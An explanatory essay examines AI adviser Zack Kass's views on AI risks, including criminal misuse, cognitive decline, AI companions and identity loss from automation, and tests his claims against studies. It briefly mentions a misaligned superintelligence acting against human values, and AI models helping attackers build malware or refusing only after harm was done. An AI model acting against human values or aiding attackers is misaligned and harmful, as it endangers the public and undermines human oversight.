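# Zack Kass on the risks of AI

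## Who is Zack Kass, and which AI risks does Kass name?

Zack Kass is an American adviser and public speaker on artificial intelligence (AI). He was head of go-to-market at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, where he ran sales, partnerships and customer success. His book *The Next RenAIssance: AI and the Expansion of Human Potential* came out in January 2026. In it, he expects AI to make human life much better, but he also names risks. These include a superintelligent machine acting against human values, criminals gaining powerful new tools, and people losing the habit of thinking, their closeness to one another or the identity they had built on work.

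### Career and business

In *The Next Renaissance*, Kass (2026) writes that he arrived at Berkeley in 2005 to study history and "took a few computer science courses". Later in 2026, in the Young and Profiting podcast episode *Zack Kass*, he said his degree was in history and computer science. His first job was at CrowdFlower, which organised people to label data for machine learning. In 2017 he moved to Lilt, a translation start-up, and in 2021 he joined OpenAI as one of its first hundred employees. By his own account, he helped its annual revenue grow from $1 million to $2 billion. He left in 2023, and in *I left OpenAI to support the AI revolution*, Kass (2023) wrote in Fortune that he could do more to shape AI's course from outside.

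Kass now earns his living advising and speaking on AI. AAE Speakers, a bureau that handles only paid events, names Coca-Cola, Morgan Stanley and Amgen among the companies he has worked with (*Zack Kass*). Another bureau, BigSpeak, wrote in *Zack Kass’ Book The Next RenAIssance Is Officially Out Today* (2026) that he had been in more than 250 boardrooms and spoken to roughly 300,000 people over the previous three years. Later that year he told Young and Profiting that he had been in over 500 boardrooms. He also invests in AI. In mid-2025, in *Ex-OpenAI Lead Zack Kass*, an episode of the research firm Info-Tech's podcast Digital Disruption, he mentioned a stake in a company building an AI-guided cane for blind people.

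None of this makes his claims false, but it is a reason to scrutinize his reassurances more than his warnings, because a company that has decided to buy AI would probably rather pay for optimism. Some warnings also help sell advice, though. In the 2023 essay, the danger Kass stressed to businesses was adopting AI too slowly and "becoming obsolete".

### The outlook behind the warnings

Kass believes that human life improves over the long run, and he opens the book with figures to support this. World literacy rose from 70% to nearly 90% in forty years, and yearly deaths fell from more than 17 per 1,000 people in 1900 to fewer than eight. Yet in several rich countries, up to 70% of people expect children to end up worse off than their parents. Kass attributes this pessimism largely to negativity bias, the tendency to give threats more weight than opportunities. When a rustle in the grass could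 be the wind or a predator, it was safer to assume a predator. He argues that people now react the same way to new technology, and that news and films reinforce this.

A bias may lead people to overrate dangers in general, but that does not establish how large a particular danger is. Kass does not attribute all fear of AI to bias. On Young and Profiting, he said that people in American cities that the digital economy passed over have good reason to be wary, as do young people who grew up with addictive screens while housing, healthcare and education became, by his figure, 280% more expensive over thirty years.

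He also thinks an optimist should give readers the bad news first. He begins Part I of the book by saying he is "obligated" to explain how AI "could (and likely will) compromise our lives" before he turns to its benefits. Chapter 3 covers the risks in 22 pages of the print edition, and Chapter 4 covers the benefits in 12. Chapters on education, banking, healthcare and work follow. In April 2026, Kass told I-Connect007, an electronics trade publication, that he also spends more of his keynote on what breaks than on what doesn't.

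### Unmetered intelligence and the two thresholds

Kass's hopes and fears about AI both start from what he calls unmetered intelligence, which is machine intelligence so cheap and plentiful that people use it like a utility. *AI Without Limits*, the insurer MetLife's notice for one of his talks, compares it to electricity. He told the SuperDataScience podcast in March 2026 that he had wanted to title his book *Unmetered Intelligence*. In *Zack Kass on today’s AI-driven renaissance*, a May 2026 interview for Global Relay's publication GRIP, he said that a clinician in a rural community can increasingly draw on the same research and diagnostic support as a specialist at a major institution. He also called abundance "morally neutral" in that interview, since cheap intelligence does not by itself make anyone wise or good.

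Kass distinguishes between a technological threshold, which is what a machine can do, and a societal threshold, which is what people want or allow it to do. A robot that can wash dishes has reached a technological threshold. Human cloning shows how far the societal threshold can lag behind the technological one. "We could, we don't," Kass told Digital Disruption. In McKinsey's *Author Talks* (2026), an interview about the book, he called the space between the thresholds the adoption gap and said one cause is that people tolerate human failure but not machine failure. People see a wrongful conviction by a jury as a mistake, but they find the same verdict from a machine dystopian.

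Kass is confident largely because he expects societal thresholds, more than technical ones, to decide the future, since humans are "still at the wheel". But a societal threshold restrains only those who respect it. A general refusal to clone people keeps hospitals and universities from doing it, but a thief can use a capable AI model without anyone's approval. Societal thresholds therefore don't rule out the misuse Kass came to fear most.

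### How the lists of risks differ

Chapter 3 of Kass's book has five headings: "Misaligned Superintelligence", "Empowered Bad Acting", "Idiocracy", "Dehumanization" and "Identity Displacement". Kass borrows "Idiocracy" from a 2006 film to describe people losing mental ability because machines let them stop thinking. Wiley's free preview ends early in Chapter 1, so only the Chapter 3 headings are public, and they don't show how likely or serious Kass considers each risk.

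His talks give slightly different lists of risks. Kass's March 2025 slides, also titled *The Next Renaissance*, list five ways AI might "complicate and compromise our lives". AssetMark, an investment-services company, posted a second set of slides with the same title on its website in March 2026. Those slides must be older, because they include an invitation to pre-order a book due on 13 January.

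| Risk | Kass, slides of March 2025 | AssetMark slides, made before 13 January 2026 | Kass, Chapter 3, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned superintelligence | No | No | Yes |
| Bad acting | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Idiocracy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dehumanization | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Identity displacement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Job displacement | Yes | Yes | No |

Misaligned superintelligence does not appear in either set of slides. This is odd, because Kass strengthened his description of the technology between the talks without expanding his list of harms to match. In March 2025 he told his audience that "we" were building machines with "human intellectual equivalence"; the AssetMark version adds "and superiority". He also moved the arrival of autonomous agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, from 2027 to 2026.

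Kass had already discussed the danger of a machine with harmful side effects in late 2024, when a journalist asked him about it, so the omission is not a denial. Slides also do not record what a speaker adds aloud. He did not drop the subject after writing the book, since both talks took place before it was published. The simplest reading is that he leaves the subject off his slides for business audiences but includes it in print. The AssetMark slides do not clearly support his remark about dwelling on what breaks, since he builds up the harms over four slides and the benefits over another four, though he may talk longer about the harms.

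In the 2023 essay, Kass called job displacement the "elephant in the room", though he took comfort from earlier upheavals that had created new kinds of work. By the time of the book, he had moved it from the list of costs to a heading in the chapter on the future of work. He explained his thinking to McKinsey in early 2026: "We are facing an identity displacement crisis, not a job displacement crisis." He expects automation to make people richer as a whole, so he worries about harm to their sense of self.

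In the book's introduction, Kass gives another list of risks: ethical dilemmas, economic disruption, technical challenges, environmental collapse, dehumanization and the loss of identity, and "above all, terrifying uncertainty". He doesn't mention criminals or superintelligence there. His lists are better understood as selections from a range of concerns than as a fixed ranking.

### The greatest worry, from 2024 to 2026

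The risk Kass puts first has varied with the date and the question. In late 2024 Mark Sullivan asked him, for Fast Company's *An ex-OpenAI exec and futurist talks about AI in 2025 and beyond*, whether job losses were the more immediate problem. Kass answered that the risk was "simply that people will lack purpose", for at least a couple of generations. He thought a general decline in thinking was very unlikely, and that people drifting into virtual reality was more likely. Misinformation was not among his main concerns, because he expected tools for checking what is real to keep pace. Later in the interview, when Sullivan raised existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future), Kass named the low-resource bad actor, a person or small group with little money who uses AI to do serious harm.

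By about June 2025, the low-resource bad actor had become Kass's main concern. Geoff Nielson, the host of Digital Disruption, challenged his optimism, saying that humanity's success in overcoming past troubles does not guarantee that it always will, and that a technology might one day let mistakes outpace any correction. Kass agreed. "The answer is yes," he said, and added that the threat of the low-resource bad actor "has never been more terrifying". He was thinking of Ukraine's drone attack on Russia on 1 June, which he took to show how much a weaker party can now do.

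Kass stated his main concern most plainly in a McKinsey interview published by mid-February 2026: "The risk that I worry about most is bad acting." He meant catastrophes that could set progress back, which he distinguished from "doom". When the interviewer asked which risk would be hardest to manage, Kass first named two others that he thinks get too little discussion: the lack of agreement on whose values an AI should follow, and systems that work well without anyone knowing why.

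Three months later, in May 2026, he gave a different answer, telling GRIP that his greatest fear was that "we sleepwalk into a future we didn't choose", without asking what to protect and who benefits. He said that if the cost of living does not fall and cures for devastating diseases do not come, people will reasonably conclude that AI does nothing for them, and "the backlash will be severe". This danger comes partly from AI delivering too little, and it also threatens the technology itself, since an angry public could turn against it. The fear also follows from his thresholds, because if people's choices decide how a society uses machines, not choosing is a serious failure.

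Kass still worried about misuse. In the same interview, he said AI's risks were not "going to stop multiplying" and called for harsh punishment of people who use cheap technology to steal. He also counted purpose among the deeper questions that AI forces people to face. He has repeatedly raised loss of purpose and misuse by individuals since 2024. His worry about living costs and public anger came later. It also takes up much of the Young and Profiting episode, where he blames politicians far more than technologists for the price of housing, healthcare and education.

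### From "optimist" to "realist", and how others heard it

In that episode, recorded after the book came out in January 2026, the host asked Kass whether he was an AI optimist. "I've stopped using that term," he replied, and called himself a "very accomplished and credible realist". This is mostly a change of label. He then said that much of the current progress was very hard to refute, and one of the book's four closing principles is "Lead with Optimism". In early 2024, after leaving OpenAI, he had described his role as "the voice of the counter-narrative" to doom and gloom.

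Noor Al-Sibai of the news site Futurism was sceptical of that earlier self-description, calling Kass "something of a self-appointed PR agent for the algorithms" in *Former OpenAI Exec Predicts AI Could Be Last Thing Humans Ever Invent*. Kass had said that he saw no evidence that AI would want to kill everyone. Al-Sibai thought this was fair, but replied that there was also not much evidence for his forecast of an AI teacher for every child in poorer countries.

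Reviews of the book were friendlier. The Kirkus reviewer, in *The Next Renaissance*, found it "guardedly optimistic" and Kass "forthright" about some of the risks, singling out demand for electricity and water, fragile supply chains and upheaval in work. The business blogger Bob Morris was warmer still. In *The Next RenAIssance*, he went through the themes of Part I almost chapter by chapter but left out the one on costs. Neither reviewer mentions criminals with AI or misaligned superintelligence, although Kass gave each its own heading. The reviewer in I-Connect007's *Dan’s Biz Bookshelf* praised the book for its optimism and for avoiding "fear-based narratives".

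Kass reports a harsher reception from the public, more for his promises than for his warnings. In a passage from the book, published online by Thrive Global as *Can AI Create Happiness*, he writes that people scoff when he suggests that the young may one day decide when they die, but that he gets "vitriol" for telling people they will work a lot less.

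## Why does Kass fear individuals with AI more than hostile states?

Kass thinks AI adds little to what a hostile government can already do, but a great deal to what one person can do. In late 2024 he told Fast Company that he did not spend time worrying about North Korea with AI. He said such regimes "already have plenty of tools at their disposal" and other countries keep getting better at managing them. A lone criminal has usually lacked the money, staff and expertise to do as much harm as a state, and Kass expects AI to supply much of this cheaply.

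Kass argues that hostile states have long been able to do serious harm, and that their rivals watch them. AI increases what a single person can do, at little cost. The share of people willing to do harm stays roughly constant, so the harm they can do grows with the technology.

Even if this is right, it shows only that individuals are gaining more from AI than states are. A government that gains less may still be able to do far more damage than a criminal.

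### Drones, theft and bioweapons

Kass's main example in mid-2025 was the Ukrainian drone attack. He told Digital Disruption that for most of history the side with more people won, but that ingenuity could now beat numbers. He then imagined smaller and smaller attackers, from a minor state to a "medium resource" actor to a jerk in a garage. The example supports only the start of that sequence, because Ukraine is a state at war and it took a security service to get the cheap drones to their targets. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the operation took more than eighteen months to prepare.

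In early 2026, Kass gave McKinsey two other examples, theft and bioweapons. He prefers to ask whether one person can now steal hundreds of millions of dollars, because he finds that more concrete than arguing about p(doom), a person's estimate of the chance that AI leads to an existential catastrophe.

But a remedy that works fairly well against fraud could still be useless against bioweapons. A single biological attack could kill a great many people, whereas a thief has to succeed many times, or against a very rich target, to do damage on a national scale, and banks sometimes recover the money.

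### Is 9% of the population dangerous?

In a mid-2025 interview, Kass said that 4% of people are psychopaths and that another "4 or 5%" have worked out how to profit from crime. By early 2026 he put the total at roughly 9% and called this group "Agent Nero". He divided the other 91% into "Agent Hero", who means well, and "Agent Zero", who does nothing. He cited no research in either interview.

The 4% figure is defensible only on a loose definition of psychopathy. Psychopathy is a set of personality traits that includes impulsiveness and a lack of empathy and remorse, and estimates of how common it is depend heavily on the test. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (2021), by Sanz-García and colleagues, pooled earlier studies and found a rate of 4.5% across all tests, but only 1.2% on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which many researchers treat as the standard. People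 with these traits also don't necessarily commit crimes.

The other 4–5% is harder to check. It also fits the argument badly, because the share of people for whom crime pays changes with the rewards and risks. Kass himself relies on this when he proposes harsher punishment to discourage them. Cheap AI could also increase that share by making crime worthwhile for more people.

The larger problem is that people who are willing to do harm are not necessarily able to. Nine per cent of the world's population is more than 700 million people, and very few of them could break into a bank's computers, with or without help. According to Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a study of how attackers use AI, how much AI helps depends largely on the attacker's skill. Unskilled attackers made malicious programs that technically worked but did little, and they could not improve them. Skilled attackers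 gained far more from the same kind of help. If that pattern holds, AI widens the gap between amateurs and experts at least as much as it closes it.

Kass's argument doesn't depend on the 9% figure, though. Even one person in a million would be about 8,000 people worldwide, and a handful might be enough to cause a catastrophe. His argument would be stronger if he dropped the percentage and asked how many people have both the intent and the skill, and how fast AI is increasing that number.

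### AI-assisted attacks

Some evidence supports Kass's view of what a beginner can now do with AI. In March, Krebs on Security (2026) described AI agents as blurring the line between "ninja hacker and novice code jockey". People also can't count on a model to refuse in time. Cisco Talos found a case in which a model objected to helping someone who ran denial-of-service attacks (flooding a website with traffic to knock it offline), but only after the person had working tools. Still, these attacks are ordinary crime, less serious than the catastrophes that Kass says could set progress back.

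The evidence is weaker for his claim that individuals matter more than states. If the benefit of AI depends on the user's skill, a government that can hire skilled attackers stands to gain a lot from it. North Korea, his example of a country not to worry about, already had "plenty of tools" but has still found uses for AI. An FBI official has described North Korean operatives who use AI-generated faces in remote job interviews, hold several jobs at Western technology companies at once and send the salaries home.

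Terrorism fits his argument better. *When AI Agents Recruit*, an article on online extremism, warns that a lone extremist could now use AI agents to recruit others, and that this is "no longer merely a theoretical possibility". Recruitment used to take an organisation, or at least much of one person's time. However, the article does not establish that lone recruiters have had much success.

### Defensive technology and severe punishment

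Kass set out his remedies most fully in May 2026, when GRIP asked him about Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic that can find and exploit software flaws that even the software's makers don't know about. He offered two "levers", better defensive technology and policy. He admitted that people laugh at the idea of solving AI's problems with more AI, but said that defenders have always fought cybercrime this way and that technology favours "the good actor" over time.

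The example of Mythos partly supports Kass's view. Anthropic intended the model for security testing, and defenders who find a flaw before criminals do can repair it. Defending against a biological weapon is much harder because the human immune system can't be updated like software.

When Kass talks about policy, he mainly means punishment. "Exceptional punishment is terrifying, and it works," he told GRIP. In late 2024 he had compared AI crime with mail theft. Stealing mail is a felony because the postal system is fragile and commerce depends on it, and he thought lawmakers could treat financial crime and deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) the same way. One weakness in the comparison is that a mail thief usually has to be in the country whose police will investigate, while someone who steals by computer can live almost anywhere.

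He would also punish the user of a tool before its maker. On Young and Profiting in mid-2026, he compared AI with chemicals and said the law should hold responsible those who use them inappropriately, because otherwise nobody will dare to experiment. He claimed that European liability rules would leave only OpenAI and Anthropic building models. His worry about competition is reasonable, but his approach gives up a useful safeguard. A developer can refuse a dangerous request before anyone gets hurt, whereas a court acts afterwards, and a person prepared to die in an attack has little reason to fear a court.

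### The Florida law

Kass's model is a Florida policy under which, he told GRIP, anyone caught attempting to steal from a senior citizen using technology is "extradited back to Florida and tried for up to 25 years". He did not name the law. The closest match is an offence the state created in 2023, set out in the Florida Senate's *Exploitation of a person 65 years of age or older* (2025). It covers taking an older person's property through deception or intimidation and includes attempts, as Kass said, but it doesn't mention technology or extradition.

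The 25-year figure does not match either. The penalty depends on the value of the property, and Florida's general sentencing statute, section 775.082, sets the usual maximum for each degree of felony.

| Value of the property | Degree of felony | Usual maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 or more | First | 30 years |
| $10,000 to just under $50,000 | Second | 15 years |
| Under $10,000 | Third | 5 years |

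Kass therefore understates the maximum sentence for large thefts and greatly overstates it for small ones, although repeat offenders can face longer terms. He may have had a different law in mind or combined two laws. Florida's *White Collar Crime Victim Protection Act* is closer to his description in one respect, because legislators wrote it to increase penalties for fraud, "particularly" against elderly victims and often through "the Internet and other electronic technology".

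Extradition between American states is routine and doesn't depend on any such law. In FOX 35 Orlando's *Scam artist extradited after stealing elderly woman's life's savings, deputies say*, a sheriff meets a suspect at the airport after New York police arrested her. Deputies accused her of tricking a woman in Daytona Beach Shores out of $32,500. Under the 2023 offence, a theft of that size would normally carry at most 15 years in prison.

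### Does severe punishment deter?

Kass says that most offenders are "risk-adjusting", so the state should "make the math stop working". But that math depends on both the length of the sentence and the chance of receiving it. If one online fraud in a thousand leads to a conviction, a 25-year sentence works out to an average of about nine days in prison per fraud. If police could raise the chance to one in ten, a sentence of only two and a half years would average about three months per fraud.

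The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the research in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and found far more consistent evidence that the certainty of punishment deters crime than that its severity does. The chance of getting caught mattered most. This is a problem for Kass's proposal, because online fraudsters have a good chance of escaping. At a U.S. Senate hearing, a speaker said Americans over 60 reported losing $4.8 billion to scams in 2024, and that many victims never report the crime because they are afraid, ashamed or believe nobody can do anything.

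The Florida Attorney General's Office described a man who defrauded a victim from prison while serving time for another crime. After his release in March 2025, he immediately targeted a 97-year-old woman. One case proves little, since the people whom a law deters never appear in court, but the risk of punishment does not seem to have deterred this man.

Offenders abroad are harder still. Tampa Free Press' *Nigerian National Extradited To Florida On Federal Elder Fraud Charges* reports that Poland handed over a suspect who faces up to 20 years in prison for his alleged part in an inheritance scam. Extradition can work, but here it took a federal case and an arrest by a cooperative government. Prosecutors attribute the scheme to a transnational criminal organisation. Such groups fall between Kass's lone individual and his hostile state, and he says little about them.

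Lawmakers have tried both approaches. *New legislation targets scammers who use AI to deceive*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes the AI Fraud Deterrence Act, a federal bill that would set maximum sentences of 20 to 30 years for fraud with AI tools. That is very much what Kass wants. A more modest 2025 Florida bill would let people serve legal papers on scammers through the online route the scammers had used to reach their victims, according to WFSU's *Bill would fight scammers targeting vulnerable Florida seniors* (2025). Unlike long sentences, the Florida bill addresses the problem that victims often don't know who or where the thief is.

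By Kass's own account, punishment addresses only about half of the Agent Nero problem. In mid-2025 he recommended it for people who have profited from crime, but said of the psychopaths, "honestly, I don't know what to do." He suggested that gene editing might one day remove psychopathy from the population, which he called one of his "crazy hot takes".

### Japan, Singapore and wrongful convictions

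In the same interview, Kass said that Western societies had been too tolerant of antisocial behaviour and too willing to try to fix people, and that "those days are probably over". He held up Japan and Singapore as models. He said that Japan warns people who show signs of psychopathy and puts them in an institution if they continue to behave antisocially. According to Kass, about 200 in every 100,000 people in Japan live in institutions, compared with two in the United States, and Singapore's rate is similar to Japan's. In return, he said, people feel safe walking home at 10 p.m. and let their children play in the street. He granted that this is easier in a homogeneous society, though Singapore has large Malay and Indian minorities.

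The comparison is weak. Japan does have more than 200 psychiatric beds per 100,000 people, but many of the patients have schizophrenia or dementia, so the figure is poor evidence of how the country treats psychopaths. The United States also confines many people, with more than 500 prisoners per 100,000 people compared with fewer than 40 in Japan, according to the World Prison Brief, an international database. If removing people from society were enough to create trust, trust should be high in the United States.

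Nielson, the host, raised the civil-liberties objection that fallible people would decide whom to remove, and that technology built on their racial and other biases might create a "hellscape" for particular groups. Kass replied that the courts are already biased, and that judges often cannot explain their decisions, even to themselves. He said a machine offers the chance "to actually not remove bias but explain bias". Someone whose bank refuses a loan could at least learn why, and people could throw out a decision if they disliked the reasoning. He did not propose automating criminal courts, though he thought GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model of the time, could do better than most small-claims judges.

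This answers part of the objection. A defendant who can see the reasons for a decision has something to appeal against, provided that the explanation matches how the machine decided. But a biased decision can still send the wrong person to prison, even if it is explained. Kass conceded that he had no answer to wrongful convictions, which other people would suffer, and called them "a price that I would be willing to pay" to get all the bad actors out of society.

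If a state tried to identify psychopaths in advance, it could wrongly flag many other people. A hypothetical test might identify 90% of psychopaths and wrongly flag 10% of everyone else. Among 1,000 people, using Kass's figure of 4%, it would correctly flag 36 and wrongly flag 96. With the stricter estimate of 1.2%, about nine in ten of those flagged would not be psychopaths.

### Why misinformation ranks low

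Kass worries much less about false information, because he expects the tools for checking it to keep pace. He told Fast Company in late 2024 that people had adapted before. He recalled that his mother admired Cindy Crawford on magazine covers when nobody told readers the photos were retouched, and said that everyone now assumes they are. Swindlers once printed fake securities that buyers had no way to check, and he thought a blockchain, a shared digital record that is very hard to alter, could help with such problems. But he also said that established news organisations must win back the public's trust, or people will struggle to know what to believe.

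That is a large condition, and checking also takes time. In testimony to the Senate's committee on ageing in July 2026, Ferraro (2026) said that nearly anyone can make deepfakes, often for free, and that social media can spread them almost instantly. A reliable test does little good if it comes after the victim has sent the money. Ferraro also warned that deepfakes can "supercharge" scams against older people, the crime that Kass wants Florida to punish harshly. Kass himself listed deepfakes among the uses of AI that should terrify offenders. He can reasonably rank political falsehood below fraud, but both can involve fake voices and faces.

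### Cheap models and concentrated power

Kass argues that AI is becoming too cheap for a few companies to control. In Info-Tech Research Group's *Former OpenAI Lead Zack Kass*, from the first half of 2025, he called DeepSeek, a low-cost Chinese model, the best evidence against "technological hegemony", since nobody can tax a service that is effectively free. He expected AI to run on people's own devices soon, and was excited that an expert hobbyist might cure cancer in a garage. In his second interview with the same host, he described the person working in a garage as the threat.

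Kass knows that these are the same development. In Super Data Science's *Unmetered Intelligence is Heralding the Next Renaissance, with Zack Kass* (2026), he said that he could run Kimi K2, another Chinese model, on his own desktop computer, and that the spread of AI would depend much less on any "monolithic power". Moments later he added that psychopaths, who he said make up "a lot of the population", would also gain new abilities.

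Kass did not say how open models could protect against monopoly without also enabling misuse, and his other views make this harder. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and close accounts, but it can do neither when people run the model on their own computers. Kass opposes making developers liable partly because liability would discourage them from releasing open models. Open models also provide only incomplete protection against monopoly. In mid-2026, Kass told Young and Profiting that China was choosing to make cheap models and leave the most advanced ones to others, so the strongest systems would still belong to a few firms.

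Kass replies that the most advanced model will eventually matter less, because society will still be absorbing earlier ones. He was about to publish a paper on this, *The Diminishing Model Returns Theory*. If he is right, there is less reason to worry about monopoly and more reason to worry about misuse. A model that can do what most businesses need can probably also be used for most fraud, and nobody can recall it once thousands of people have downloaded it.

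## What does Kass think AI could do to people's abilities, relationships and sense of purpose?

Kass also names three harms that, unlike theft or terrorism, could come from ordinary people using AI as its makers intended, without anyone wanting to do harm: idiocracy, dehumanization and identity displacement. Dehumanization here means roughly weaker human ties, though he doesn't define it in his interviews.

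### Vicious and virtuous friction

Kass traces idiocracy to convenience. In Super Data Science Podcast's *SDS 975* (2026), he distinguished "vicious" friction, or pointless effort, from "virtuous" friction, or effort that builds ability. Medical paperwork is vicious, and he told GRIP that AI should get rid of billing, insurance approvals and redundant tests. Learning to read well is virtuous, even for a child who could have a machine read everything aloud. He told McKinsey that learning the piano is virtuous too, because it also teaches a person what it is like to try to master something. Kass argues that rich societies, in trying to remove pointless effort, also lost much of the useful effort.

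Kass has become much more worried that AI could cause general cognitive decline. In late 2024 he put the chance at "a very low percentage" because, he told Fast Company, "every generation is smarter than the last". In early 2026 he told McKinsey that "vapid brain rot" was "a very imminent threat", and that people could now "outsource all of their critical thinking" and still live comfortably. That March he said Gen Z, the generation born between about 1997 and 2012, appeared to be the first in a long time not to be smarter than the one before.

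Kass doesn't blame AI for the decline so far. On Young and Profiting, he dated it to 2012, when children got phones, and said it grew worse around 2015, as summer jobs disappeared, and again in 2020, when lessons moved online. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, too late to have caused any of these changes. That timing doesn't show much about what AI will do next, though, and children who have already lost the habit of reading may be quicker to let a machine do their homework.

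### Is Gen Z less able than millennials?

Test scores have fallen in some countries, but Gen Z was not the first generation affected. Bratsberg and Rogeberg examined the intelligence tests that Norway gives its conscripts in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018). Scores rose for men born up to about 1975 and then fell, and the youngest men in the data sat the test before 2012. The same fall appeared between older and younger brothers, which points to upbringing or schooling rather than genes. That supports Kass's view that environment matters, but Norway's decline began long before the smartphone.

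School results fit his date better. In PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, average reading scores in member countries began to slip after 2012. Between 2018 and 2022, reading scores fell another 10 points and mathematics scores fell 15, but the pandemic makes those later falls hard to interpret.

His claim about prodigies is weaker. He says Gen Z has "nearly a standard deviation" more geniuses or savants, but a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average, so it's unclear how many more he means. His examples don't help much either. One is the musician Jacob Collier, who he says learned his instruments on YouTube. Collier was born in 1994, so he is usually counted as a millennial, and his mother is a violinist and conductor who teaches at London's Royal Academy of Music.

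### Does motivation decide who gains?

Kass calls the split between prodigies and everyone else an "intellectual K-curve", after the letter's diverging arms. He says people who want to learn use technology to improve, while people who would rather do nothing decline. He told Young and Profiting that the difference depends on "how badly you want it", not on college, home town or parents' wealth. He even thinks the existence of the second group is worth celebrating, because only a wealthy society lets people do nothing.

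Recent trials suggest that the way people use AI matters at least as much. Google DeepMind (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*, reported a randomised trial in which teachers led classes using the company's Gemini tutor for eight weeks. Mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress, and stronger students gained most. Their larger gains look like the upper arm of the K, but strong students are not always the keenest, and some may have had better schooling beforehand.

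Liu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in a randomised trial across 30 instructors at one US university, reported in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*. Access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations among sections of the same course. The two trials differ in too many ways to show why one group gained and the other lost.

Bastani and colleagues (2025) came closer to an answer in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, because they varied the tool. They gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students either an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, a version that offered hints instead of answers, or no AI. During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised scores by 48% and the hinting version by 127%. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% worse than those who had practiced without AI, while those who had used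 the hinting version scored about the same as that group.

Students were randomly assigned their tools, so motivation can't explain that gap. The students who lost the most didn't think they had learned less. A person can badly want to learn and still end up on the lower arm of the K without noticing.

Kass's account of phones raises a similar problem. He says adults owe Gen Z "an enormous apology" for handing them an addictive device, yet he also says that young people who scroll all day have chosen to. Addiction makes that choice much less free. Money also still matters. Alpha School, one of the schools he most admires, charges about $40,000 a year at its Austin campus. Its pupils learn from software for two hours a day and spend the rest on exercise and life skills.

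### Dehumanization and AI companions

In late 2024, Kass worried about people drifting into virtual reality and losing touch with those they know. He told Fast Company that if most people came to prefer it to physical life, the result would be "catastrophic for population growth and quality of life".

Early in 2026, Kass described the worst case to the podcast host Jorgenson, in *The Next Renaissance, AI Reality vs Hype, and a Movement of Hope*. They were discussing *Her*, a film in which a lonely man falls in love with an AI system and is heartbroken to learn that it also loves hundreds of other people. Kass finds his heartbreak hopeful because it means the man still needs a real human bond. Kass said that in a true dystopia, the man wouldn't care.

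He therefore treats unhappiness as a kind of safeguard. He argues that heavy phone users are miserable and so will want to change, and that Gen Alpha, the generation after Gen Z, has watched them and will avoid the same habits. Kass points to busy parks, museums and theatres as early signs of this change, but his claims about its size are inconsistent. He told Jorgenson that Gen Alpha uses social media "multiple standard deviations less per day", but a few months later he said on Young and Profiting that the decline was "subtle now".

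"Subtle" is more accurate. In October 2025, John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times reported on a survey of 250,000 adults in more than 50 countries, which found that time on social media peaked in 2022 and had fallen by almost 10% by the end of 2024, most of all among the young. But people who leave social media don't necessarily go back to spending time with each other. Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a survey of American teenagers, found that 72% had tried an AI companion, a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner. About a third found these conversations at least as satisfying as those with real friends, though most still spent more time with their friends.

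*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports one of the larger experiments on loneliness. For four weeks, 981 adults talked to ChatGPT by text or voice on randomly assigned topics. Those who used it most each day were lonelier, depended on it more and socialised less. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that talking to an AI companion made people feel less lonely straight afterwards, by about as much as talking to another person did.

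Both findings can be true, and together they weaken Kass's safeguard. If a chatbot eases loneliness every evening, it also removes the discomfort that he expects to drive people back to human company. His own example of Japan and South Korea also suggests that misery doesn't always correct itself. He says people there are caught in a "death loop", where unhappy people have fewer children and a shrinking population makes everyone unhappier. He exaggerates when he calls them "the most miserable people on earth", since the World Happiness Report of 2025 ranked Japan 55th and South Korea 58th out of 147 countries.

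### Work as identity

In *The real cost of job automation isn’t economic, it’s identity*, an extract from his book, Kass (2026) argues that people who lose their jobs to automation can't easily replace the part of their identity that came from the job. He calls the fear that people will starve a "red herring" because automation makes goods cheaper and work safer, and he told McKinsey that people will always find new things to do. He thinks employers also overlook the effect on identity. He told GRIP that a company bringing in AI asks its staff to "renegotiate their sense of professional worth", which is much harder than learning a new tool.

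His main evidence is the American dockworkers' strike of October 2024, in which automation was a central issue. Kass interviewed seven members of the union. Five believed they could find other work, four said community was the most important part of the job, and one said he would keep having children until he had a son who could join. Seven volunteers can't speak for nearly 50,000 strikers. Kass also writes that the union wasn't asking for higher wages, but its members cared about money as well as their way of life. The union had demanded a 77% rise over six years, and they went back to work after three days with an offer of about 62%.

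He also says that 51% of Americans in a 2023 Pew survey called their job a central part of their identity. Pew's *How Americans View Their Jobs* (2023) reports that 39% of workers said their job was extremely or very important to who they are. The 51% seems to be the share who were highly satisfied with their jobs. Even at 39%, identity displacement could hurt tens of millions of people. One contributor to Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Essays–Chapter 5* estimates that about 30% of people already see AI as a crisis of identity and purpose, as well as a threat to jobs.

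### The oncologist's bedside manner

Kass's hope for these people comes from his father, a cancer doctor in his late seventies. At a ceremony honouring him, a patient said that several oncologists had given her the same prognosis and recommended the same treatment. (Kass said four when he told the story to Info-Tech Research Group in early 2025, and three a year later.) She chose Dr Kass because he gave her hope. "The bedside manner is no longer a feature," she said. "It's the product." Kass had been ready to abandon his book, but he started writing again the next day. He had always thought his father mattered because he was brilliant, but he now concluded that as machines supply more of the knowledge, people will value one another for courage, humour and compassion.

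The story shows that a patient can choose between equally good experts based on kindness, but not that people will be able to earn a living from kindness once expertise is cheap. The patient still needed a licensed oncologist, and far fewer people can become oncologists than can be kind, so kindness alone pays less. Home health and personal care aides in the United States, whose work depends heavily on patience and compassion, earned a median of $34,900 in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

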